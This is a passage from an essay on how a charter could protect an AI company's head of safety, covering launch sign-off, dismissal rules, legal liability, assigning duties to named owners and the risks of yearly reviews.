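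If the safety officer must sign a report before a model launches, the officer can refuse when it arrives too late to read. The chief executive then has to accept the delay or state in writing that the model will launch anyway. The post's charter still works only if the board committee reads what it receives. If the directors approve whatever management wants, the officer will have a secure job but little influence, and no one may notice until there is an accident.

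Protection can also keep the wrong person in place. Silicon Valley Bank had good reason to replace its chief risk officer, and a rule preventing that would have been harmful. The charter allows the committee to dismiss an officer for poor work, but directors with little technical knowledge might struggle to tell an officer who is too cautious from one who is inconvenient to management. Paul Christiano's appointment to the SSC makes this less of a problem at OpenAI than at most companies.

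Many good candidates might refuse a job that could ruin them. The charter creates no new personal liability, and the officer named as responsible need not be blamed automatically when something goes wrong. Britain originally planned to make senior managers prove that they had acted reasonably in such cases, but Parliament dropped the idea before it took effect. The regulator now has to prove that they acted unreasonably. A company could apply a similar standard when disciplining the officer and promise to pay the officer's legal costs, except in cases of dishonesty.

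British banks still fill their risk posts under this regime, but the best candidates may have turned the jobs down, and AI companies are recruiting from a much smaller pool. However, a charter may make a head of safety feel less exposed, because it leaves a record of the warnings they gave and who overruled them.

The objection to fixed structures is harder to dismiss, because AI changes so fast. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, treated persuasion as one of its main categories of risk, but the April 2025 version did not. A charter creating a head of persuasion risk would have been out of date in 16 months. This is a reason to protect duties instead of departments, and to let the company reassign each duty as long as it always has a named owner. Under that rule, OpenAI could still have reorganised its safety teams as often as it did in 2026.

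A yearly review makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also gives management a regular chance to ask for weaker rules. Anthropic pointed to its rivals when it dropped its promise to pause, and another company could use the same argument against the rule on empty posts. The committee should be most sceptical if management asks to suspend that rule while a finished model still needs a signature.
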